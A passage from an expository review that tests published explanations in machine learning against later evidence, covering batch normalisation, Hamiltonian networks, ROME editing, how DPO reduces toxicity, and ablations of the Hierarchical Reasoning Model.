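A second measurement addresses the objection about drift by using the network's real updates. Santurkar and colleagues computed each layer's gradient before ($G$) and after ($G'$) updating all the earlier layers. The difference $\lVert G - G' \rVert$ measures how much those updates change the layer's gradient. Networks with batch normalisation had about as much of this shift as plain ones, and often more. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the plain version had almost no shift, while $G$ and $G'$ were nearly uncorrelated in the normalised version, which still trained far better.

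They also tried dividing the activations by other measures of their size, such as the average absolute value. The input distributions shifted more with these variants than with no normalisation, yet training improved about as much as it did with batch normalisation. Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that steadier inputs cause the gain.

### The smoothness explanation

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother, which allows gradient descent to take larger and more reliable steps. This landscape has a height, the loss, for every setting of the weights, and gradient descent repeatedly steps downhill. If the slope changes abruptly, a long step can end at a higher loss, whereas in a smooth landscape the slope remains a good guide for longer.

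They supported this with a theorem about a single normalised layer. Let $y$ be the $m$ outputs of one node over a mini-batch, $\hat{y}$ their normalised values, $L$ the loss of the plain network and $\hat{L}$ the loss of the normalised one. Then

$$\lVert \nabla_{y} \hat{L} \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left( \lVert \nabla_{y} L \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, \nabla_{y} L \rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \nabla_{y} L, \hat{y} \rangle^2 \right)$$

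Adding a constant to all of the node's outputs, or stretching them about their mean, doesn't change the normalised values. Neither change affects the loss, so the two subtracted terms remove those components from the gradient. The factor in front shrinks what remains if the raw outputs have a wide spread, which Santurkar and colleagues say is usual in practice. In their experiments, gradients early in training were nearly a hundred times more predictable with batch normalisation.

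The theorem compares two networks that have the same weights at one moment. In real training, their weights soon differ, and what matters is how smooth the landscape is along each network's path. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) and came to a different conclusion.

Their argument starts from a limit on the step size. If the loss along some direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, a step of size $\eta$ changes the distance from the minimum from $x$ to

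$$x - \eta a x = (1 - \eta a)\,x$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature $a$ of 15, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.5, so gradient descent converges. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step overshoots further than the last. The boundary between the two is a curvature of $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. Cohen and colleagues found that when each step uses the whole training set, the greatest curvature tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and stay there while the loss keeps falling unevenly.

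Two versions of a small image network, one with batch normalisation and one without, were trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at the same range of step sizes. Santurkar and colleagues' own measure, the "effective smoothness" in the direction of the next step, rose to $2/\eta$ in both versions, where $\eta$ is the step size. The normalised version still trained faster at every step size, so a smoother path cannot be the reason.

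Cohen and colleagues also reinterpreted the 2018 results. In one of the original graphs, made with a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, the values for both networks hover around 20, which is $2/\eta$. Another graph shows a large advantage for batch normalisation in the 25-layer network, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times as long as the actual training step. When Cohen and colleagues measured it over the actual step, the advantage disappeared.

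Cohen and colleagues do not fully rule out the smoothness account. Their detailed comparison covers training on all the data at once, whereas developers almost always use mini-batches. They agree that the measure fluctuates less in normalised networks, and suggest that smoothness at long distances may explain why such networks can take larger steps. This matters because the two fastest networks in Ioffe and Szegedy's table both used a higher learning rate, although the table does not separate its effect from that of the other changes. Smoothness doesn't seem to explain why a normalised network trains faster at the same step size. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) proposes a compromise in which batch normalisation smooths the route through the landscape rather than the landscape itself.

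### Rival explanations since then

Several other explanations rely on a property that Ioffe and Szegedy had already pointed out. If every weight feeding a normalised layer grows by a factor $a$, normalisation cancels the change:

$$\mathrm{BN}\big((aW)u\big) = \mathrm{BN}(Wu)$$

where $u$ is the layer's input and $W$ its weights. The gradient for the enlarged weights is smaller by the same factor, so large weights automatically receive smaller updates. The length of a node's list of weights thus ceases to affect the output, and only its direction matters. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) asks whether this separation of length from direction explains at least part of the success. In its favour, weight normalisation, a technique that separates the two without normalising activations, speeds up training in a similar way.

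*Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) attributes the method's success to the starting point it gives the network. A network with ordinary activation functions divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and batch normalisation fits those regions to the training data before any learning happens. To isolate this effect, the researchers computed the normalisation values once, at the start, and then froze them. Networks that began this way learned faster and ended up more accurate than networks with other starting points. The experiment is a good test because it keeps the proposed cause and removes the continual renormalisation. It shows that a better start contributes to the method's success, but not that it is the whole explanation.

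Santurkar and colleagues had also claimed a benefit at the start of training, in a lemma stating that the nearest good setting of the weights is at least as close with batch normalisation as without. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refuted the lemma using a one-node network and three training examples. They start at the plain network's best weights, (1, 3), so the lemma implies that these weights are also optimal with batch normalisation. But the normalised network's gradient there is (−0.34, 0.11), and at an optimum it would be zero. The calculation is correct, and it shows the error in the original proof, which assumed that an optimum before normalisation is still one afterwards. The title overstates this result, because one counterexample disproves a statement about all networks but leaves open whether batch normalisation usually helps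 at the start. The frozen-values experiment suggests that it does.

Faster training is also distinct from better performance on new data. To explain the latter, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) argue in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that normalisation, combined with a routine shrinking of the weights, steers gradient descent towards flatter parts of the landscape, which many researchers associate with good performance on new data. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) considers smoothness in a different sense, as a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. It assumes that the inputs to the normalisation layers vary widely, and finds that each such layer then tightens this limit, so the total reduction can be exponential in the number of these layers.

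*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on exactly how batch normalization works, although explanations based on optimisation dominate. The original account is still taught. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the method as a solution to internal covariate shift, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as chasing a moving target. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) mentions the smoothness account and calls it complementary to the original one. That view is hard to reconcile with the noise experiment, in which batch normalization still helped although the inputs were unstable. The secondary benefits that Ioffe and Szegedy listed, such as tolerance of high learning rates and of badly scaled weights, are easier to defend.

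### Hamiltonian neural networks

With batch normalisation, the supposed cause was a side effect of the method. Hamiltonian neural networks have the supposed cause built in, as a law of physics. These networks predict how a mechanical system, such as a swinging pendulum, will move. In classical mechanics, positions $q$ and momenta $p$ (mass times velocity, in simple cases) describe the state of the system. A single function $H(q, p)$, normally the total energy, determines how they change over time $t$ through Hamilton's equations:

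$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

An ordinary network for this task, called a neural ODE, takes $q$ and $p$ and outputs the two rates of change directly. A Hamiltonian network outputs one number, its estimate of $H$, and the program obtains the rates of change by differentiating that estimate. The estimate then stays constant throughout any predicted motion, whatever function the network has learned, because

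$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, credited the gains to this built-in conservation law. Their networks trained faster and generalised better than ordinary ones on problems that included two bodies attracting each other and a pendulum seen only as pixels. Their picture of a weight on a frictionless spring makes the explanation persuasive, because the ordinary network predicts that the motion will gradually die away, as if there were friction, while the Hamiltonian network predicts that it will continue for ever.

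But a prediction can conserve energy and still be badly wrong. For a suitable weight and spring, the true energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(q^2 + p^2)$. If a network learned $q^2 + p^2$ instead, its predicted motion would conserve the true energy perfectly, but the weight would oscillate twice as fast as it should. Another network might get the speed right but lose a little energy with each oscillation. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much conserving energy contributes to accuracy.

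Gruver and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, took the design apart to answer it. They examined energy conservation and a related geometric property of Hamiltonian motion called symplectic structure, which includes the preservation of volume in the space of positions and momenta. Neither explained the advantage over neural ODEs. They then turned to a feature that had attracted less attention, the second-order form of the equations:

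$$\frac{dq}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = A(q, v)$$

The first equation just defines velocity $v$ as the rate of change of position. A network with this equation built in only has to learn the acceleration $A$. Hamiltonian networks also have this form if their energy function is the sum of the usual kinetic term in momentum and a potential term that depends only on position. A neural ODE can have it too, without any conserved quantity. The spring shows how the two constraints differ. The second-order form rules out the motion at double speed, because position must change at the rate $v$, but it permits an acceleration of $-q - 0.1v$, which includes friction.

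Gruver and colleagues therefore ran neural ODEs and Hamiltonian networks, each with and without the second-order form. The form accounted for most of the advantage that others had attributed to conservation, and neural ODEs that had it could match Hamiltonian networks on systems that conserve energy. The form also suits systems with friction. Developers who believed the original account would have kept the conservation law and accepted that their networks could not model a robot whose joints lose energy.

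Hamiltonian networks did still outperform neural ODEs with the second-order form on one kind of problem, a chain of pendulums described by angles instead of horizontal and vertical positions. In such coordinates, the formula for the energy is much simpler than the formulas for the accelerations, so it is easier for a network to learn. This vindicates Greydanus and colleagues' decision to learn $H$, but again for a reason other than conservation. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, still describes Hamiltonian networks and several related models as improving their predictions by learning conservation laws.

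### Editing facts with ROME

A trained language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, presented a method for changing such a fact without retraining the model, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They chose where to make the change with a technique called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

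1. The model completes the sentence normally, and the researcher records its intermediate states and the probability of "Seattle".
2. The researcher adds noise to the input numbers for "Space Needle", and the probability drops.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores one state to its value from the first run. The amount by which the probability recovers is the tracing effect of that state.

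The effects were strong in the middle layers at the last word of the subject, here "Needle". They were especially strong in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each word separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks store facts, so an editor should change facts there.

ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k_*$, the key, identifies the subject, and the product $Wk_*$, the value, carries what the model has stored about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the later layers answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

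$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys of other text and keeps the disturbance to them small. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended.

That algebra holds whatever $W$ contained before, so a successful edit is weak evidence that $W$ stored the old fact. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total and passes the total on, so an edited block can add enough support for "Paris" to outweigh the support for "Seattle" from elsewhere in the model.

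Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noted that many studies had validated their claims about location by editing the suggested place and checking that the behaviour changed. They objected that this check doesn't show whether edits work better where localisation is stronger, whether the place is necessary, or whether another place would work better. They tested the first of these by comparing, for a large set of facts, the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong effect in some layer should be easier to overwrite there than a fact with a weak one.

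They found essentially no relationship between the tracing effect and editing success. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did, and they could overwrite facts by editing layers other than those where tracing had located them. They repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In one variant, which closely resembles the tracing procedure, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the original answer anyway. The tracing effect did help to predict success in this variant, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

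This refutes the inference from tracing to editing more clearly than it refutes the tracing itself. Restoring a state shows that the state is enough to bring back an answer when the input is damaged. An edit shows that a change in one place can override what the rest of the model contributes. Both results can be correct for the same model without identifying a single place where the fact is stored. A modest explanation for ROME's success is that its procedure finds a value that the later layers turn into the new answer, and installs it in a layer where such values take effect. Tracing may have led Meng and colleagues to a layer that works well, but differences in tracing effects between facts do not explain why an edit to any particular fact succeeds.

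### Preference training against toxic output

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way to train a language model on pairs of answers, one that people prefer and one that they reject. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta\left[ \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} \right] \right)$$

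where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability from the original model, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did. The method's inventors, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), justified it by showing that it pursues the same goal as an older and more complicated procedure, which first trains a separate model to score answers. Their account says what the training aims for and leaves open what happens inside the model. If preference training makes a model less toxic, it would be natural to suppose that the training has removed whatever produced the toxic text.

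Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tested that supposition, mainly on GPT-2, an early language model. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and then searched the feed-forward blocks for nodes whose outputs point in the same direction as the probe. When active, these nodes make the model more likely to produce insults and swear words. DPO hardly changed their output weights, so the model could still produce toxic text. But the nodes were active less often, because many small weight changes had together moved the running total away from the values that activate them.

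Lee and colleagues then tested this account by enlarging the input weights of a few toxic nodes so that they activated more easily. The model became toxic again, which is good evidence that the training had bypassed these nodes without destroying them. It also helps explain why people can undo such training so easily.

The intervention does not show how much of the original improvement came from making those nodes less active. Suppose training lowers a toxicity score from 100 to 40, and the toxic nodes account for 12 points of that 60-point drop. Making these nodes far more active than they were before training could still bring the score back to 100, even though most of the drop came from other changes. To measure the nodes' share, a researcher has to reduce their activity in the original model by the same amount as training did and see how far the score falls.

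*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in four language models, the largest with eight billion weights, and found that the toxic nodes accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts in activity across the feed-forward nodes. Some nodes pushed less towards toxic text, and others pushed harder away from it. Reproducing the combined shifts of four such groups of nodes reduced toxicity by about as much as DPO itself. Lee and colleagues were therefore right that the capacity for toxic output survives and that the changes are widely distributed, but the few conspicuously toxic nodes they emphasized account for a minority of the effect. Researchers who begin with the strongest signal a probe can find are likely to make this kind of error.

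## Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model succeed because of its hierarchy?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, named their network after the feature they credit with its success. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights, compared with hundreds of billions in some language models, and it learns each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. The team tested it on very hard Sudokus, on finding the shortest path through 30 × 30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. An ARC-AGI task shows two or three grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

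"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" compared HRM with language models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and with a plain transformer of the same size. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, in which each position in the input can draw on information from the others. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Benchmark | HRM | Plain transformer | o3-mini-high |
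|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Wang and colleagues also reported near-perfect accuracy on hard Sudokus from 1,000 training examples. That overstates the result, because HRM came close to perfect only in experiments that trained it on 3.8 million puzzles.

### Two modules and an outer loop

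HRM keeps two intermediate states, $z_L$ and $z_H$, each with 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle. A low-level module, $f_L$, updates $z_L$, and a high-level module, $f_H$, updates $z_H$:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, \tilde{x}), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the puzzle in numerical form. Both modules are four-layer transformers of the same design. In the main experiments, they ran on this schedule:

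1. The low-level module updates $z_L$ twice while $z_H$ stays fixed.
2. The high-level module updates $z_H$ once.
3. Both steps repeat, and an output layer turns $z_H$ into a complete answer. These six updates make up one segment.
4. The next segment starts from the current states and produces a new answer, for up to 16 segments. This repetition is the outer loop.

During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one after every segment and adjusts the weights each time, which Wang and colleagues call deep supervision. To save memory, it computes gradients only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming the states have reached a fixed point, where a further update would change nothing. A halting signal, also computed from $z_H$, estimates whether to stop or run another segment. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) notes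 that this signal saves time only in training, since HRM runs all 16 segments in tests.

For ARC-AGI, the developers split each task into single input–output pairs and attach a puzzle identifier to each. HRM receives one input grid and the identifier. It never sees a task's examples together, so it has to learn during training which transformation belongs to which identifier. The training data therefore include the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not the answers to their test grids. The developers also make about 1,000 altered versions of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. At test time, HRM answers every version, the program reverses the alterations, and the two most common answers are used as the two attempts.

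### The comparison with the brain

Wang and colleagues modelled the two modules on the brain, where slow higher areas guide fast lower ones. In their account, the high-level module does slow, abstract planning and the low-level module does rapid, detailed computation. They expect this to help because a network that applies one module repeatedly tends to settle, after which further passes achieve little. In HRM, the low-level module is supposed to settle on a partial result, and the high-level module then changes the context so that the low-level module works towards a new one. They call this hierarchical convergence.

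As evidence, the model's developers plotted how much each state changes from step to step. The low-level state settled, then jumped whenever the high-level state changed. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the plotted network ran seven low-level steps per cycle for seven cycles, whereas the networks behind the published scores ran two steps per cycle for two cycles. Even in the plot, the low-level state was far from settled after one update, when the theory assumes it has reached a fixed point.

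The comparison with the brain rests mainly on the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a set of activations varies in:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. On 100 Sudokus, the ratio was 89.95 for the high-level state and 30.22 for the low-level one. In an untrained copy the two were almost equal, at 40.75 and 42.09, so the difference came from training. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have higher ratios than lower ones.

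Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A high ratio could also come from storing answers, without any planning. The output layer computes the answer from $z_H$, so $z_H$ has to contain a full grid of digits, and the solutions to 100 Sudokus differ in many ways.

Wang and colleagues also compared architectures at increasing depth on the set of 3.8 million Sudokus. Standard networks stopped improving as they got deeper, while HRM came close to perfect accuracy. This favours the design as a whole, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the paper has no table of ablations, which makes it hard to tell which parts of HRM help. In the benchmark table above, the plain transformer was the only rival architecture trained in the same way. Wang and colleagues say that HRM adds both the hierarchy and the adaptive outer loop to it, so the comparison can't show which of the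 two produced the gain.

### Replacing the hierarchy

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, separates the sources of that performance. ARC Prize first checked the headline score, which it gives as 41%, by testing HRM on 100 semi-private tasks that are not available online. HRM scored 32%. It also scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. ARC Prize considers the nine-point drop on the high side of normal, because the public and semi-private tasks have not been matched for difficulty. It would have expected a score of about 10% or less if HRM had overfitted the public tasks. Chance also plays a part, because a score of 32% on 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly five points.

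They then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its training settings. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 35.7% for the transformer and 39.0% for HRM.

Some details favour Wang and colleagues. HRM and the transformer performed equally well with a single pass through the outer loop, but HRM did better with more than one. Its lead shrank again as the number of loops grew. HRM's performance also fell when the analysts increased or decreased the number of high-level or low-level steps. But HRM does more computation per loop than the transformer, so its small advantage could come from either the hierarchy or the extra computation.

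The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Adding a single refinement, by going from one loop to two, raised the score by 13 points, and eight loops doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 loops but tested with only one scored over 15 points more than a network trained and tested with one. Extra loops at test time added little, as Wang and colleagues had also found for ARC-AGI. Repeated correction during training gave HRM better weights, which produce better answers even on the first pass. It would therefore be misleading to say that HRM does well on these puzzles because it deliberates for longer.

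ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation tasks, without the 560 other tasks in the original training set, and it still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from the example pairs of the tasks it was tested on, and relatively little from general skill learned from other tasks. ARC Prize describes this as storing a small program for each task in the weights. It compares HRM with an earlier system by Liao and Gu, which trains on each task separately and scores 21%. ARC Prize suspects that HRM would score about the same if trained that way, but did not test this. Altered versions of the tasks also mattered, though 300 per task worked nearly as well as 1,000.

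HRM therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was absent from training. When ARC Prize raised this, the developers replied that changing it would be a complex engineering problem. They said that earlier versions had taken the example pairs as input and worked well on larger datasets of the same kind, but that identifiers worked much better on ARC-AGI, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not test this. In this reply, the developers defended the identifier as a practical choice but did not address the ablation of the hierarchy.

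### Sudden solutions and false fixed points

If the outer loop is responsible for much of the model's success, how it works needs explaining. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined the loop on Sudoku, treating each segment as a single step and ignoring the division into modules.

Ren and Liu began by assuming that HRM stops changing its answer once it has found the correct one. This held for the hard test puzzles that HRM solved, but on puzzles with only one row missing, or even one cell, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it reached the solution and then changed it, and sometimes it never filled in the one empty cell. It can also change the given digits, because nothing in its design forces it to copy them. Ren and Liu attribute these failures to the training data, which contain only extremely hard puzzles and so include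 few positions close to a solution. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed the failures, which supports their explanation.

Ren and Liu then followed individual hard puzzles from segment to segment. Averaged over all puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as one would expect of gradual refinement. On a single puzzle, it typically drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero. During the plateau, the state is often near a false fixed point, a stable state that corresponds to a wrong grid. In one example, HRM reached the correct answer within two segments if it started close to the right state, but stayed stuck if it started close to the wrong one. Along a straight line from the false fixed point to the true one, the number of broken Sudoku rules rose slightly before falling to zero. This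 would make the false answer a local optimum, although they don't claim that HRM minimises the number of broken rules.

They conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning, in the sense that it adopts the first stable state it reaches. They therefore gave it more attempts at each puzzle. They relabelled the digits to create nine equivalent versions, and they also ran ten copies of the network saved at different stages of training. In both cases they took a majority vote among the runs that halted.

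| Version of HRM | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 55.0 |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9 |
| Vote over saved copies | 64.2 |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2 |
| Both votes | 85.4 |
| All three changes | 96.9 |

Relabelling the digits, for example by swapping the 3s and 7s, helps HRM. It would not help a solver that followed the rules of Sudoku, because the rules are the same for every digit. HRM evidently does not treat the digits as interchangeable, even though it was trained on relabelled puzzles.

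These results still don't establish that HRM is guessing. Majority votes also improve the answers of language models that write out their working, so a benefit from extra attempts doesn't rule out reasoning. Sudden success doesn't either, since a person who corrects one wrong assumption in a Sudoku may fill in the rest within a minute. The experiments do show that most segments on a hard puzzle make no visible progress and that HRM has no reliable way of moving away from a wrong answer, which is a poor match for a planner that directs a series of useful sub-computations.

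### What the two states contain

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) re-examined the two modules by training several networks of about HRM's size on the same Sudoku data. Two of the networks applied a transformer repeatedly to a single state, for up to 16 steps. At their best, they solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles, while a transformer that made only one pass never solved more than 0.4%. Rodrigues and Kang report that the better of the two slightly outperformed HRM, which solved 93 of 200 puzzles (46.5%) in a separate sample.

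This comparison also helps with the confound in ARC Prize's analysis. The better single-state network passes its state through eight layers per step, whereas HRM uses 24 per segment, so extra computation can't explain why the simpler network kept up. The comparison has a different weakness, though, because Rodrigues and Kang used the published HRM without retraining it but picked the best of several saved versions of each rival by its score on the test puzzles. The choice of version mattered a great deal, since the network that scored 51.4% scored only 25.4% two epochs later (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The safest conclusion is that a network without a hierarchy can reach about the same score, although perhaps less reliably.

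Swapping the states between puzzles helps show what each state does. On Sudoku, replacing the high-level state with one from another puzzle reduced the share of correct cells by 60.6 percentage points at an early step and 66.7 at the last, and pushed the output towards the other puzzle's digits. Replacing the low-level state at the same steps reduced the share by 2.3 and 0.1 points. The high-level state therefore seems to hold the emerging solution to a Sudoku.

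On mazes, the pattern was largely reversed. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it reduced the share by 26 points. But setting the low-level state to zero at any single step never lowered the share by more than 4.5 points. Perhaps HRM can rebuild a missing path from its other inputs but goes wrong when it receives a false one. If one module were a general planner and the other a general worker, each should play the same role in both tasks, but their roles differ.

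Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes. A linear probe on either state could detect with about 88% accuracy whether a digit clashed with another in its row, column or box, and the probes for valid paths in mazes reached 92% to 96%. But deleting the direction a probe found hurt performance no more than deleting a random one. They conclude that HRM doesn't necessarily depend on a variable that a probe can read.

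That fits what Elazar and colleagues found for BERT, but this test is weaker than their repeated deletion. Rodrigues and Kang removed only one direction from a state with 512 numbers per cell, so much of the information may have survived elsewhere. The result is evidence against a single special direction for rule violations, but it does not show that HRM ignores them. The similarity between the two modules is more relevant to the hierarchy. The figures for row clashes were 88.3% from the high-level state and 88.2% from the low-level one, whereas one might expect a clearer difference if one module specialised in abstract strategy and the other in detail.

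Rodrigues and Kang looked for a small set of important features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. They infer from these similar losses that HRM spreads its computation over the whole state. But 1,799 of the 2,048 features in their dictionary were never active or were active less than 0.1% of the time, so deleting 50 at random may remove almost nothing. They also measured both losses against a run without any intervention, so some of the damage may come from translating the state into features and back.

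### Simpler networks with better scores

Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed a simpler reading of the two states, in which $z_H$ is just the current answer and $z_L$ is working memory. She built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) on this idea. A single two-layer network does both jobs. It updates the working memory six times with the puzzle among its inputs, and then updates the answer once without the puzzle, so the presence or absence of the puzzle indicates which job to do. With five to seven million weights, TRM reached 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, 85.3% on Maze-Hard, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. (The Sudoku score comes from a variant that solved no mazes at all.)

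Her ablations on Sudoku-Extreme separate parts of the original account that HRM had combined:

| Version of TRM | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One network, two states | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4 |
| Seven states | 77.6 |
| One state | 71.9 |
| Gradients through the last updates only | 56.5 |

Separate modules did not help, although that version also had twice as many weights, which may hurt accuracy when there is so little data. With HRM's shortcut for computing gradients (last row), TRM did hardly better than HRM's 55.0%, so the assumption about fixed points seems to have reduced accuracy far more than any choice about modules. But the drop to 71.9% with a single state is evidence for Wang and colleagues' account, because it shows that something about having two states mattered, at least in this design.

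Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer an explanation. When they trained the plain single-state version, it got over 99% of the training puzzles right but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles by the end. It had memorised. They argue that the second state prevents this because it changes slowly and the answer has to pass through it. Their own network has one state, $s$, whose channels (the numbers in its list) change at different speeds:

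$$s_d \leftarrow (1 - a_d)\,s_d + a_d\,o_d$$

where $o_d$ is the network's latest output for channel $d$, and the rate $a_d$ runs from 1 down to 1/49. A channel with rate 1 keeps only the latest output. In the slowest channel, an output still has about 54% of its original weight 30 passes later. The answer comes only from the slower half of the channels, and the rates vary randomly during training.

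With the same number of weights and the same amount of computation, this network beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and matched it on mazes. Glass and colleagues had tuned both networks, so the comparison is fairer than most in this debate. They mention an ablation by Ge, Liao and Poggio in which HRM's low-level module alone did about as well as the full model, but they also cite a language modelling study in which a network with two speeds did better than one with a single speed. These results may be compatible, since Glass and colleagues' own design has no planner or separate modules but still separates fast and slow processing. That part of the brain-inspired design may help by protecting against memorising.

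### What explains the scores

HRM is impressive for its size, so the claim about performance mostly holds, except for the near-perfect Sudoku results and ARC-AGI-2. Wang and colleagues' claim that the hierarchy causes the performance fails as stated. On ARC-AGI-1, an ordinary transformer in the same pipeline scored only a few points lower, and on Sudoku, single-state networks did about as well. A slow path to the answer probably helps, but a network can have one without two modules.

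The claim about content is only partly right. On Sudoku, the high-level state carries the solution, but a partial solution is not an abstract plan, and on mazes the path is mainly in the low-level state. Swapping the states changes the output, so later computation clearly uses both, but no experiment has shown that it uses them as plans and instructions. The design has remained attractive regardless. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model of nearly two billion weights that keeps the fast and slow modules. It compares them to fast and slow human thinking, and also classes the design as a looped transformer, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly.

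The better explanation depends on the puzzle. On ARC-AGI, most of the score comes from training on many altered versions of the evaluation tasks' own examples, with a correction after every segment. On Sudoku, using the same weights repeatedly raises the share of puzzles solved from almost none to about half. It is less clear why repetition works so much better than a larger or deeper network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small repeated networks overfit less when data are scarce, but says she has no theory to support this.

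## Do networks built around parse trees, program modules or named concepts use them as intended?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's developers assigned roles to two lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Other developers have built networks with readable parts, such as a parse tree, a program with named steps or a list of named features. Their accounts of these networks are easier to check, because researchers can compare the tree, the step's output or the feature with what a person would have produced.

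### Trees that a network invents

A parse tree groups the words of a sentence into units. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the man has the telescope if "the man with the telescope" is a unit, and the speaker is looking through it if "saw the man" is a unit. A tree-structured network combines the lists of numbers for two neighbouring words or phrases into one list, in the order the tree gives, until a single list represents the whole sentence.

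Networks built around parse trees usually get them from a parser trained on linguists' trees. A latent tree model is given no correct trees and learns to build its own while training on another task. Developers reported better results with these models than with conventional parses, which suggested that the models had found a grammar better suited to the task.

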